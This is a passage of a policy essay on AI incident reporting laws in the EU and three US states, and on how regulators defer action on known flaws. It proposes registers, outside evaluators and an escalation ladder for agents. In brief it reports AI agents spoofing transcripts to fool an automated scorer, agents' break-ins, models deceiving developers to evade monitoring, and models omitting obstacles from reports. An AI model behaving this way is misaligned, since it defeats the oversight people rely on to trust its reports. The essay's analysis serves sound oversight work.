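The Omnibus added another deadline. If a national authority has good reason to suspect that one of these providers has broken the Act, it can ask the AI Office to step in. The Office then has four months to say that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. Once it opens a formal investigation, it must end it with a published decision, even if it finds no breach, but it has no deadline for doing so. The Office can therefore most easily let a problem go without explanation when it hasn't opened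 an investigation and no national authority has asked it to step in. NHTSA dropped the 2007 airbag proposal before an investigation had opened.

### No one to bind before December 2027

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it currently binds almost no one. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act, including the one that contains Article 6, which sets the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts. Until then, a provider can argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk.

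The Omnibus's clause on older systems has the same result. If a high-risk system was on the market before the new start date, the Act applies to its provider only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. This covers every high-risk system on sale today. No clause in the Omnibus explicitly suspends Article 73, but these two provisions together have that effect. Duties under other laws continue, so a company whose medical device uses AI must still report accidents under the EU's device rules.

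### Weighing the postponement

The main reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. This was a reasonable concern, because without them the seller of a hiring system would have had to guess how accurate the law required it to be. The bank cases suggest three more questions about any decision to wait: whether the situation is likely to improve, whether anything limits the damage in the meantime, and whether the authorities can measure that damage.

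The situation may well improve, since the standards are on their way. But some of the Commission's guidelines are due only in August and September 2027, three or four months before the first new date, and nothing happens if they are late. Legislators could then postpone the rules again for the same reason. The last postponement, in the Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Companies that had spent money preparing for August gained less than those that had counted on a delay, so more of them may count on one next time.

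Companies can sell as many high-risk AI systems as they like before December 2027, so nothing limits the damage during the wait. By contrast, the FDIC restricted the growth of the weak savings banks it supported in the 1980s. The clause on older systems also gives companies a reason to launch early, because once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it can keep selling identical units after the deadline with no new obligations.

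A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell it to private employers for years without meeting the accuracy rules or reporting incidents, as long as it never changed the design significantly. If fixing a flaw required a significant redesign, that would bring the tool under the Act, so the company would have a reason to leave the flaw alone. How often this happens will depend on how strictly authorities interpret "significant", because companies update most software frequently. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

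The postponement also suspended the incident reporting that would have shown the harm caused by waiting. A company does not need a technical standard to report that someone has died. Legislators could have postponed the accuracy rules and kept incident reporting, though they would have had to let the classification rules start on time. Thrift regulators similarly gave up their measure of losses when they rewrote the accounting rules.

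The policy writer Anton Leicht makes a more general criticism, summarised in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Leicht thinks the AI Act has faltered through repeated delays, and that governments without a leading AI developer at home should concentrate on how people use AI instead of trying to constrain the companies that build it. By that argument, the EU postponed the wrong part of its law, because it delayed the high-risk rules, which cover uses, while the rules for developers of general-purpose models went ahead on time.

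### The most powerful models

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models that the EU considers risky to society as a whole, mostly those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, sets specific deadlines. According to METR, signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. They have 10 days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

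Meta did not sign the code, so it must show in some other way that it complies, and no fixed number of days applies to it. The Commission would therefore have to argue in each case that a delay was undue. It could surely do so for a delay of six months, so Schwab and colleagues go a little far in arguing that nobody can breach a reporting duty that has no stated period.

Neither Article 55 nor the code gives the AI Office a deadline to act on a report about a model, even though the rules for models are in force. The EU's seven-day deadline applies only to systems whose rules it has postponed. Different bodies receive the two kinds of report, and according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), none of them has a mandate to combine or publish the reports. An official who receives one report about a model may therefore never see the others that would show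 a pattern.

### Three states, one template

California's law, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's law follow on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the three as using the same core template. They cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and they require developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

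- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

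*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that New York's legislature first wanted a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the final version of the law uses California's definition.

A developer in California has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In Illinois the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by calling the facts uncertain. In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about an incident that puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

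None of these states appears to have an equivalent of the EU's seven-day deadline. Under California's statute, as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" the reports it receives, but it has no deadline for the review and no duty to act afterwards. It may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same wording for its emergency management agency and attorney general. In New York, reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, and a detailed comparison by the accounting firm KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), lists no duty for that office to act on them.

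The state laws let the attorney general sue for civil penalties, but they give the offices that receive the reports no power to make a developer repair or withdraw a model. If one of these offices reads about a dangerous flaw and does nothing, it is mostly because it lacks the power to act, though letting a late report go unpunished would be forbearance.

Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they can be penalized for breaking it. This framework is the authority's strongest tool. Like a recall notice, it contains specific promises the authority can enforce, but developers write it themselves and have a strong incentive to promise little.

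California's penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. The EU's maximum is 3 percent of yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. Smaller developers also have to report incidents, but California and Illinois penalize only large ones for failing to do so. A start-up with plenty of investors and few customers could therefore train a very powerful model and ignore the reporting duty without penalty.

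Illinois also requires each large developer, from January 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send that copy to the state. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. METR points out that the audit checks whether the developer wrote and followed its framework, not whether the model is safe. The auditor will describe any material departures from the rules, much as a bank examiner lists findings. But the Act does not require the state to follow up, and unresolved findings piled up at Silicon Valley Bank under similar conditions.

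Illinois has done more to fund its scheme. Each large developer must pay a share of the state's cost of running it, and may not operate a covered model there without filing a yearly statement and paying the fee. The AI Office is legally promised "adequate resources", but that promise depends on the EU's budget.

| | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, most powerful models (Article 55 and code) | California | New York | Illinois |
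|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 in practice | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| Who reports | Provider of the system | Developer of the model | Developer of the model | Developer of the model | Developer of the model |
| Trigger | Death, serious harm, disrupted infrastructure, infringed fundamental rights | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen weights or lost control, catastrophic harm, some deception of the developer | As in California | As in California |
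| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| What the authority must do | Take appropriate measures within 7 days | Nothing by a set date | Review the report, no deadline | No duty listed by KPMG | Review the report, no deadline |
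| Published | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2029, redacted audit reports |
| Maximum penalty | Administrative fines | 3 percent of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

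California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027. It will probably give little more than a count of incidents, because the law requires the office to combine the reports and remove the companies' names. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and Illinois has a similar exemption. There are decent arguments for secrecy, since a report may describe a security hole that others could exploit. But the public will not be able to compare what a state knew with what it did, as the *Post-Gazette* and ProPublica could with the FDA's database.

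### Near misses and flaws that have hurt no one

Suppose an AI agent at a waterworks switches off the chlorine, and an operator notices and restores it before anyone drinks the water. The agent would probably have the same flaw at every other waterworks that uses it. But nobody was hurt and the supply never stopped, so none of the five regimes would clearly require a report. The American states' 24-hour rule would not apply either, however great the danger, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents.

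The definition of an incident determines when a developer must report the theft of a model's weights. Under the EU's code, the developer must report the breach itself within five days. In the three states, the developer has nothing to report until the theft leads to death or injury, which it probably wouldn't see happen.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found one reporting trigger in state law that requires no harm, the clause on models that deceive their developers. The clause is narrow because it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it and requires signs of a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-ins of summer 2026, which injured nobody, would have been reportable under California's law only through this clause.

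The code of practice defines near misses, but Schwab and colleagues explain that developers need not report them to the AI Office as incidents. The developer first judges whether the event materially undermines its earlier case that the model's risks are acceptable. If it does, the developer updates its safety documents and sends them to the Office. The company, which knows most about the event, therefore decides whether the regulator learns of it, as Philips did when it judged that it need not report complaints about its foam.

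State laws also require large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summary could include a near miss inside the company, but the developer decides how much detail to give.

Gomez and colleagues designed an eight-step test for deciding which incidents deserve an international response and tried it on ten cases. Five qualified for full escalation, two for an alert and three for neither. The test screened out an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, even though it includes a step for near misses. Near misses are hard to sort, and a duty to report all of them could leave an authority with more reports than it can use, as has happened at the FDA.

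Incident laws can also miss harm that accumulates. At the peak of the Grok scandal, people were producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues rate a single image as moderate harm and all of them together as severe, but the EU and California assess each incident separately. Other harms have no clear starting point. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation counts as the incident, and the estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused the risk.

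Most flaws that developers publish at launch are of this steady kind. A model that guesses when it does not know the answer will do so at about the same rate every day. None of the five regimes requires a report until one of those guesses causes serious harm and someone traces the harm to it.

### Twenty other jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues looked for the same duties in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, France and Germany, that are influential in AI but have no developer of the most advanced models. They searched laws, guidance, national strategies and bills up to July 2026, and recorded missing rules as well as existing ones.

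The survey found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of serious-incident reporting. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates had none, and France and Germany had only those in EU law. Of the 27 provisions, 19 set no consequence for failing to report. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those are European, and the third covers generative AI in Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, no company that provides an AI model has a binding duty, already in force, to report a serious incident. The survey did not cover American states.

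Schwab and colleagues judge a reporting duty by four elements: someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. The test is sensible for companies, but it doesn't cover what the authority does with the report. A law could have all four elements and still let the authority leave the report unread. In the survey, almost every body that evaluates AI in these jurisdictions lacks the power to act on its findings, which suggests that incident reports may not lead to action either.

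No jurisdiction in the survey has a binding duty to report a near miss. South Korea comes closest, with voluntary guidelines that call for financial firms to report immediately if an AI incident that could grow into a threat to the financial system has occurred or may occur. Unlike under the EU's code, the firm does not first have to decide that the danger is material. India has considered a database where companies could report incidents without penalty, on the theory that they report more when they have less to fear.

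The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rated 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. It found that fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### American banks and generative AI

In April 2026, US bank regulators issued guidance on how banks should manage the models they rely on, but left out generative AI, which includes the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Examiners can still object to unsafe practices, including a bank's unsafe use of a chatbot.

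An examiner who thinks a bank relies too heavily on a model that guesses would now find it harder to object. Under the bank regulators' new definition of an unsafe practice, she would have to show what the accepted standard of prudence is, and the regulators' own guidance on models no longer helps her. There is a case for waiting to issue new guidance, since guidance on such a fast-changing technology could be out of date within a year. The Korean guidelines suggest a middle course, in which a regulator can ask for incident reports before it has settled how banks should manage the technology.

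### Washington and the states

The federal government has no equivalent of the state laws and has tried to limit them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge "onerous and excessive" state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so in March 2026 the White House followed it with recommendations for a federal law. In August KPMG still thought it unclear whether the administration would challenge the three safety laws.

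When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law in July, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, the Daily Herald reported. All three state laws let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if state officials have designated the federal rule as at least as strict.

A federal law that overrode the state laws and set up its own reporting would therefore change little, and might give the reports to an agency with more power to act. If it overrode them without replacing the reporting requirements, the reports would stop. State officials would no longer be deferring action on flaws, because they would not know about them.

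## How AI oversight could avoid deferring known flaws

Current AI laws specify when companies must report an incident but leave authorities largely free not to act on the report. Lawyers, researchers and members of Congress proposed many remedies in 2025 and 2026, mostly ways to investigate or stop AI systems. Few address delay by officials who already know of a flaw. The histories of banks, cars and medical devices suggest some further measures, but these are inferences, and nobody has tried them on AI.

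### A public list of open flaws

Officials can put off a decision more easily when nobody outside the agency knows it needs to be made. Drivers' complaints about GM's ignition switch lay in NHTSA's files for a decade, and the FDA kept millions of device reports out of its public database.

Public lists of AI failures already exist. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied one of the largest, the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on press reports. Since 2023 its editors have also recorded companies' official responses, but only 5.8 percent of new incidents had one. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, thinks such lists suit public accountability better than government use, and has published a proposal for Congress to set up an official reporting system. A shared system would also show patterns that one agency misses. *Who Can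 Say No?* (2026) cites the UN's scientific panel on AI for the point that some patterns stay hidden from any one country or organisation, because each sees too few of the incidents.

These systems record incidents. The car and device cases suggest that, to expose deferral, a register would have to list flaws, with the date the first evidence arrived, how far officials accept that evidence, and the date of their next decision. Forty similar reports would make one entry, so the register would stay much shorter than the FDA's database. It could also include the results of companies' own investigations, which EU law does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out.

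Listing flaws in a public register could make companies less candid about them. American regulators supervise lending discrimination in confidence, and *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) accepts that this can make lenders more candid, although it also hides what the regulators do. A public entry could also lead attackers to a security hole. Software companies and officials already handle that problem by fixing a hole before they publish it, and *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends copying this practice for AI. The register could show at once that a flaw exists and when the authority must decide, but leave out the technical details until a fixed date. Companies would still be somewhat less candid, which is a reason to keep minor flaws off the list.

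### Outside measurement, and the money for it

AI developers run most of the tests of their own models. The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements with developers, as Tech Policy Press notes. When a member of Congress asked OpenAI for the logs of its agents' break-ins, the company replied but did not release them, according to Rep. Casar's office (2026).

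Outside evaluation is the proposal with the widest support. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend a "trust but verify" approach with legal protection for outside evaluators, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of leading developers. According to Rep. Lieu's office, a bipartisan group of six House members proposed independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside the laboratories, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. State legislators have been less sure. New York and California dropped mandatory outside evaluation from their bills before they became law, while Illinois kept it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from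 CSIS, a Washington think tank.

An outside evaluator can still do a poor job. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the US regulator of company auditors found deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits it reviewed for 2022. Those auditors work for the companies they audit. An AI evaluator may also have to rely on records that the agents themselves have altered. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI's agents had learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they ran. About 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained some spoofing, all of it small in scale. The spoofing seemed intended to fool an automated scorer rather than people.

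These cases suggest two safeguards, though neither is an established proposal. The authority should choose the evaluator and the tasks to examine, and developers should store records where the agents can't change them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adds a way to compare evaluations. It counts an hour of testing with full access to a model's internals as one hour, and an hour through the public interface as a fifth of an hour, so 500 hours of outside chat testing counts as 100 hours. The weights are illustrative, but they would stop a company from presenting restricted access as thorough scrutiny.

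An evaluator who works for the authority needs public money. Gailmard and colleagues report that the American institute that later became the Center had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. They describe the shortage but don't propose a fee. Illinois now charges developers for the cost of its scheme. A 0.05 percent levy on the sales of one company with $20 billion in annual sales would raise $10 million a year.

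A regulator funded by fees may come to treat the companies it oversees as customers, especially if they can choose their regulator. Setting fees by a statutory formula would reduce that risk if every covered developer paid into one fund and no payment depended on a regulatory outcome. The thrift regulators also removed their examiners' pay from annual budget negotiations, but only after lenders had made most of the bad loans.

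### Duties to act, and waivers that end

Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had good evidence but no deadline for acting on it. AI law has the same gap. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks and finds that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Under the EU's code of practice, for example, a developer promises to withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the developer itself judges whether they are. The Commission can order a general-purpose model off the market, but no measured condition requires it to.

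The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to stop running a model after a defined type of incident. It would also require large developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models. The bill would give the Secretary a power that is now lacking, but the Secretary could still choose to wait. The 1991 bank law suggests adding a trigger that determines when the Secretary must act.

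Mehta's plan comes closest to such a trigger for AI. It ties a developer's safety requirements to measured risk, as international rules tie a bank's required capital to the riskiness of its assets. He prefers averaging risk over recent weeks or months to using a single cut-off, because companies steer around cut-offs or hurry to cross them before the rules tighten. But one dangerous result on a test declared in advance would tighten the controls at once.

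Mehta also worries about the opposite failure, in which a government uses its safety powers to punish a company that has fallen out of favour. In June 2026 the US government forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models without disclosing a specific national security finding, according to Perez. A published trigger would help here too, because an official who invented a reason to act would have to explain why the trigger had not been met.

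No trigger fits every case, so officials need a lawful way to delay action, like the bank regulators' written 90-day exceptions. Gailmard and colleagues recommend expiry dates for AI reporting rules, and Mehta recommends them for his whole scheme. Applying expiry dates to waivers for a single flaw is an inference from banking. Each waiver would name the flaw, give the reason for waiting and limit the product's growth while it lasts.

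Officials may keep renewing a waiver, just as EU legislators could postpone the high-risk rules again. To make renewal harder, the law could require evidence that did not exist when the official signed the first waiver, and let the restriction take effect automatically if nobody renewed the waiver.

### Making withdrawal affordable

Even a strict duty to act will fail if acting does too much damage. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database and kept 1,213. In roughly 80 percent of those, nobody stopped the system. Of the 632 cases in which a stop was possible but did not happen, he attributes 506 to missing legal authority. That figure depends heavily on his decision to count deepfakes as a legal gap. In cases involving agents or physical harm, the gap was usually technical.

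Agents are hard to stop because their parts run in different places. If the developer shuts off the model, commands it has already issued may still run. If a customer cuts off one tool, the agent's program may find another. Perez identified six points where someone could intervene, from the model to the power supply, and found no law that provides for halting an agent at several of them together.

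Withdrawing a product also disrupts its users. Anthropic restored access to its two models in stages, ending on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal, once it had trained a filter against the known way around the safeguards. Perez thinks current rules almost entirely neglect such conditional returns. Mehta proposes emergency shutdown plans modelled on the "living wills" in which large banks explain how they could be closed safely. Microsoft already asks its developers, in an internal standard, to describe how they would return to an earlier version and how long that would take.

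A written plan for switching to a fallback may not work when it is needed. The shortage of breathing machines after the Philips recall is a reason to rehearse the switch. A developer could move a small share of its customers to the fallback every few months and record what breaks. Keeping an old model running as the fallback costs money, though, and the old model has its own flaws. The fallback could instead be the same agent, restricted so that it needs a person's approval to pay, delete or send anything. A hospital or waterworks would also need a way to operate without AI, since a sudden shutdown could do more harm than the flaw.

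### Investigators who do not enforce

In American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. This separation lets investigators criticise the regulator, whereas an agency investigating its own failure would have little reason to press hard for changes. After a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations. In February 2026 its chair publicly attacked a House bill on aviation safety (AM 590 The Answer, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down' after 67 deaths*). By late March the sponsors had revised a bill that would require the FAA and two government departments to act, according to the NTSB (2026).

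Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a similar federal body for serious AI incidents. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, it could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts. To protect companies, it would open an investigation only after a clear trigger, limit the investigation to that incident, and shield some confidential information.

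The NTSB cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, and an AI investigator's advice could also be ignored. American law partly deals with this by requiring the transport secretary to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days. An AI law could include a similar duty. Finding experts is a harder problem, since most people who understand these models work for the companies that build them. An investigator could hire some of them for a single case, as long as it didn't involve their own employer.

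Fortune (2026) overstated slightly in arguing that the public knows about the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to tell. Hugging Face found and announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, but no public body could have traced it to OpenAI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked the White House to open an investigation with independent auditors. Wijk and colleagues ran the main outside inquiry. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and concentrated on one week in July. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any important redaction. Their scope excluded earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process, so they did not examine why the company missed the warning signs of late May. In September Senator Richard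 Blumenthal wrote that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026).

A full review would also examine what the authority knew, as inspectors general do after an expensive bank failure. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a private body that would comment publicly whenever a company stops a model or reports an incident. The idea comes from a Swedish council of senior judges who say whether a proposed law is sound before parliament votes. That would help, but a body without legal access could judge only the answers people gave it. Reviewers should also look at a few restrictions that turned out to be unnecessary, to avoid rewarding only early action. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models would be a good first case.

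### A ladder for an AI agent

Suppose a company sells an agent that pays invoices, books travel and updates records, completing a million tasks a month. An action is unauthorised if neither the customer's instructions nor the published rules allowed it. Each month an evaluator chosen by the authority examines a random sample of tasks. The thresholds in this table are invented.

| Step | Tasks with an unauthorised action, per 10,000 | The developer must | The authority must |
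|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 or more | Explain the cause within 14 days | Open a public register entry |
| 2 | 8 or more | Have a person approve payments, deletions and outside messages | Check within 7 days that the approvals work |
| 3 | 16 or more | Take no new customers | Set a date for a correction or withdrawal |
| 4 | 32 or more | Move customers to the tested fallback within 48 hours | Order this if the developer has not done it, or publish a waiver |

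A break-in at an outside organisation would lead straight to step 3 whatever the rate, following Mehta's fast route.

Two published designs have parts similar to the ladder's. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) sets its thresholds in advance. If a model becomes too toxic after its final training, the rules block it, restore the last version that passed, and require new tests. In *CENTRY* (2026), a risk rating of 0.977 triggers the strictest of three settings for where a system may look up information. The rule applies before anyone knows whether the system's answer was wrong, because the setting is easy to reverse. Both designs control the AI system, and the ladder also gives the authority duties.

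If the evaluator samples only 10,000 tasks a month and the agent's true rate is 2 bad tasks per 10,000, the sample will contain two bad tasks on average, but chance alone will produce four or more in 14 percent of months. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84 percent. An authority watching 20 equally sound products would get about three false alarms a month, and its staff would soon learn to ignore them. Requiring two bad months in a row would cut each product's yearly chance of a false alarm to 18 percent but would delay the response to every real problem.

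A larger sample of 50,000 tasks works better. Step 1 then requires 20 bad tasks, and a sound agent reaches that number in about 0.3 percent of months, or at least once in 4 percent of years. An agent with a true rate of 6 per 10,000 reaches it in 98 percent of months. The evaluator would need software to screen so many tasks. If the software wrongly flagged one good task in 1,000, it would flag about 50 of a sound agent's good tasks along with the 10 bad ones, and a person could read all 60 in a day or two.

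These figures assume that failures are independent, but one customer's odd set-up might cause half of them, just as one test scenario caused four of Anthropic's first six break-ins. The evaluator should report how many customers the failures came from. The mild first step limits the harm done by chance failures. Even with the small sample, a sound agent has only a 0.1 percent chance of reaching step 2 in a given month.

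Suppose the larger sample contains 24 bad tasks in February, a rate of 4.8 per 10,000, and the developer has to explain. In March there are 47, a rate of 9.4, and people begin approving payments. On 11 April the developer releases a new version. That month, the old version has 16 bad tasks among 16,700 sampled, and the new one has 13 among 33,300, a rate of 3.9.

The new version is almost certainly better, because at March's rate the same number of tasks would have included about 31 bad ones. It still inherits step 2 until it has a full sample of its own, so that a developer can't escape a restriction just by releasing an update. In May it has 11 bad tasks in 50,000, and the approvals end. Customers of an honest developer have put up with several extra weeks of approvals. The evaluator could shorten this delay by drawing all 50,000 tasks from the new version's first week, since the agent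 completes more than 200,000 tasks a week. Because the ladder depends on the size of the sample, it can work even for a company that updates its model every week.

The developer would also have to keep the old version and its records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends retaining activity logs, system documents and information about the tools an agent used. Without them, nobody could later tell whether the April update fixed the cause or only hid it.

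A company could lower its rate without improving the agent, for example by getting customers to agree to almost anything when they sign up, so the authority would have to define "unauthorised" itself. Mehta suggests publishing the company's own figure beside a standardised one so everyone can see the gap, much as Japan's regulator did with the banks' loan grades.

### Are AI tests good enough?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) is more pessimistic about any scheme that relies on tests, arguing that nobody can yet build a benchmark that guarantees how a model will behave after release, because nobody knows the mechanisms that govern its behaviour. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) accepts that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard. Mehta concedes that AI has no equivalent of a balance sheet to audit, and that ratios and tiers could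 give false assurance.

These are good reasons not to reduce a model's safety to one score. The ladder for AI agents avoids some of the difficulty by counting what an agent does in real use, but it would miss a danger that has not yet appeared. Capital ratios are also less settled than they look, since Japan's banks scored much worse under American rules than under their own. The American bank ladder was useful because it tied a fixed response to an imperfect number. Weak measures should lead only to steps that are easy to undo.

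AI thresholds will need frequent revision, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend, but revision can become forbearance, as it did when regulators lowered the capital minimum for thrifts. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* requires a documented justification for any change to a threshold. An authority could also apply a looser threshold only to new cases, so that the change could not spare a product already facing action under the old one.

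### Will companies report less?

If every report can lead to a penalty, companies have a reason to report less. Aviation addresses this problem through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the FAA. Pilots and others can voluntarily report mistakes and near misses. The public sees only anonymised reports, and the person who reports gets protection from some FAA penalties, such as the suspension of a flying certificate. For AI, Gailmard and colleagues recommend compulsory reporting of the most serious events and voluntary, protected reporting of the rest, with no protection for wilful negligence.

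Aviation is only a partial model for AI. A pilot who admits a mistake reveals something the airline might never have known, whereas an AI company that reports a flaw is often describing a product it earns money from. Protection for reporting therefore makes most sense for employees and for near misses. A company could be immune from fines for flaws it reports promptly, but still have to correct them. Philips would not have qualified, because it withheld thousands of complaints.

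The ladder also uses sampled tasks, not reports, as its trigger, so a company gains nothing on the ladder by staying quiet, and reporting more near misses doesn't move it up. Gailmard and colleagues note another reason to prefer samples, which is that an authority can't tell from reports how often a system fails unless it also knows how much people use the system.

### Weights that nobody can recall

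Step 4 does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that further training by users can remove the controls built into a model, although controls on the platforms hosting it can persist. After release, an authority could still warn users and ask hosting companies to stop serving the flawed version, but it could not reach copies on private computers.

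Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, so a regulator that waits to act may lose the chance to prevent the release. The usual argument for patience is that waiting preserves the regulator's options, but here the cautious step is to postpone the release while someone tests the model with its safeguards removed. Researchers and small companies would lose access during the testing, and a developer in another country might ignore a request to postpone. These drawbacks are reasons to keep the testing period short and fixed, and to apply it only to the most capable models.

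### When to wait

Waiting is justified when there is good reason to expect a recovery, the damage is contained, and the authority can measure it and stop waiting. One part of the calculation changes for AI. A bank that recovers costs its insurer nothing, but a flawed agent keeps doing harm until the repair arrives. Waiting is cheaper if:

(harm during the wait) + (chance that the repair fails) × (cost of withdrawing later) < cost of withdrawing now

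Suppose withdrawing the agent now would cost its customers $6 million. The developer has a 75 percent chance of fixing it within a month, during which the flaw would do $1 million of harm. If the repair failed, withdrawal would cost $8 million. Waiting would therefore cost $3 million on average ($1 million plus 25 percent of $8 million), so the authority should sign a one-month waiver. If the developer signed up customers freely during that month, the harm might reach $3 million and the later withdrawal $16 million. Waiting would then cost $7 million on average, and the authority should withdraw the agent immediately. It should also do so in the original case if a tested fallback had cut the cost of immediate withdrawal to $2 million.

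By this test, keeping OpenAI's latest models on sale looks reasonable even though they sometimes fail to mention obstacles, because a partial fix exists and customers can check the work. The EU's wait until December 2027 for accuracy rules in high-risk uses looks much harder to justify, because nothing limits or measures the harm in the meantime.
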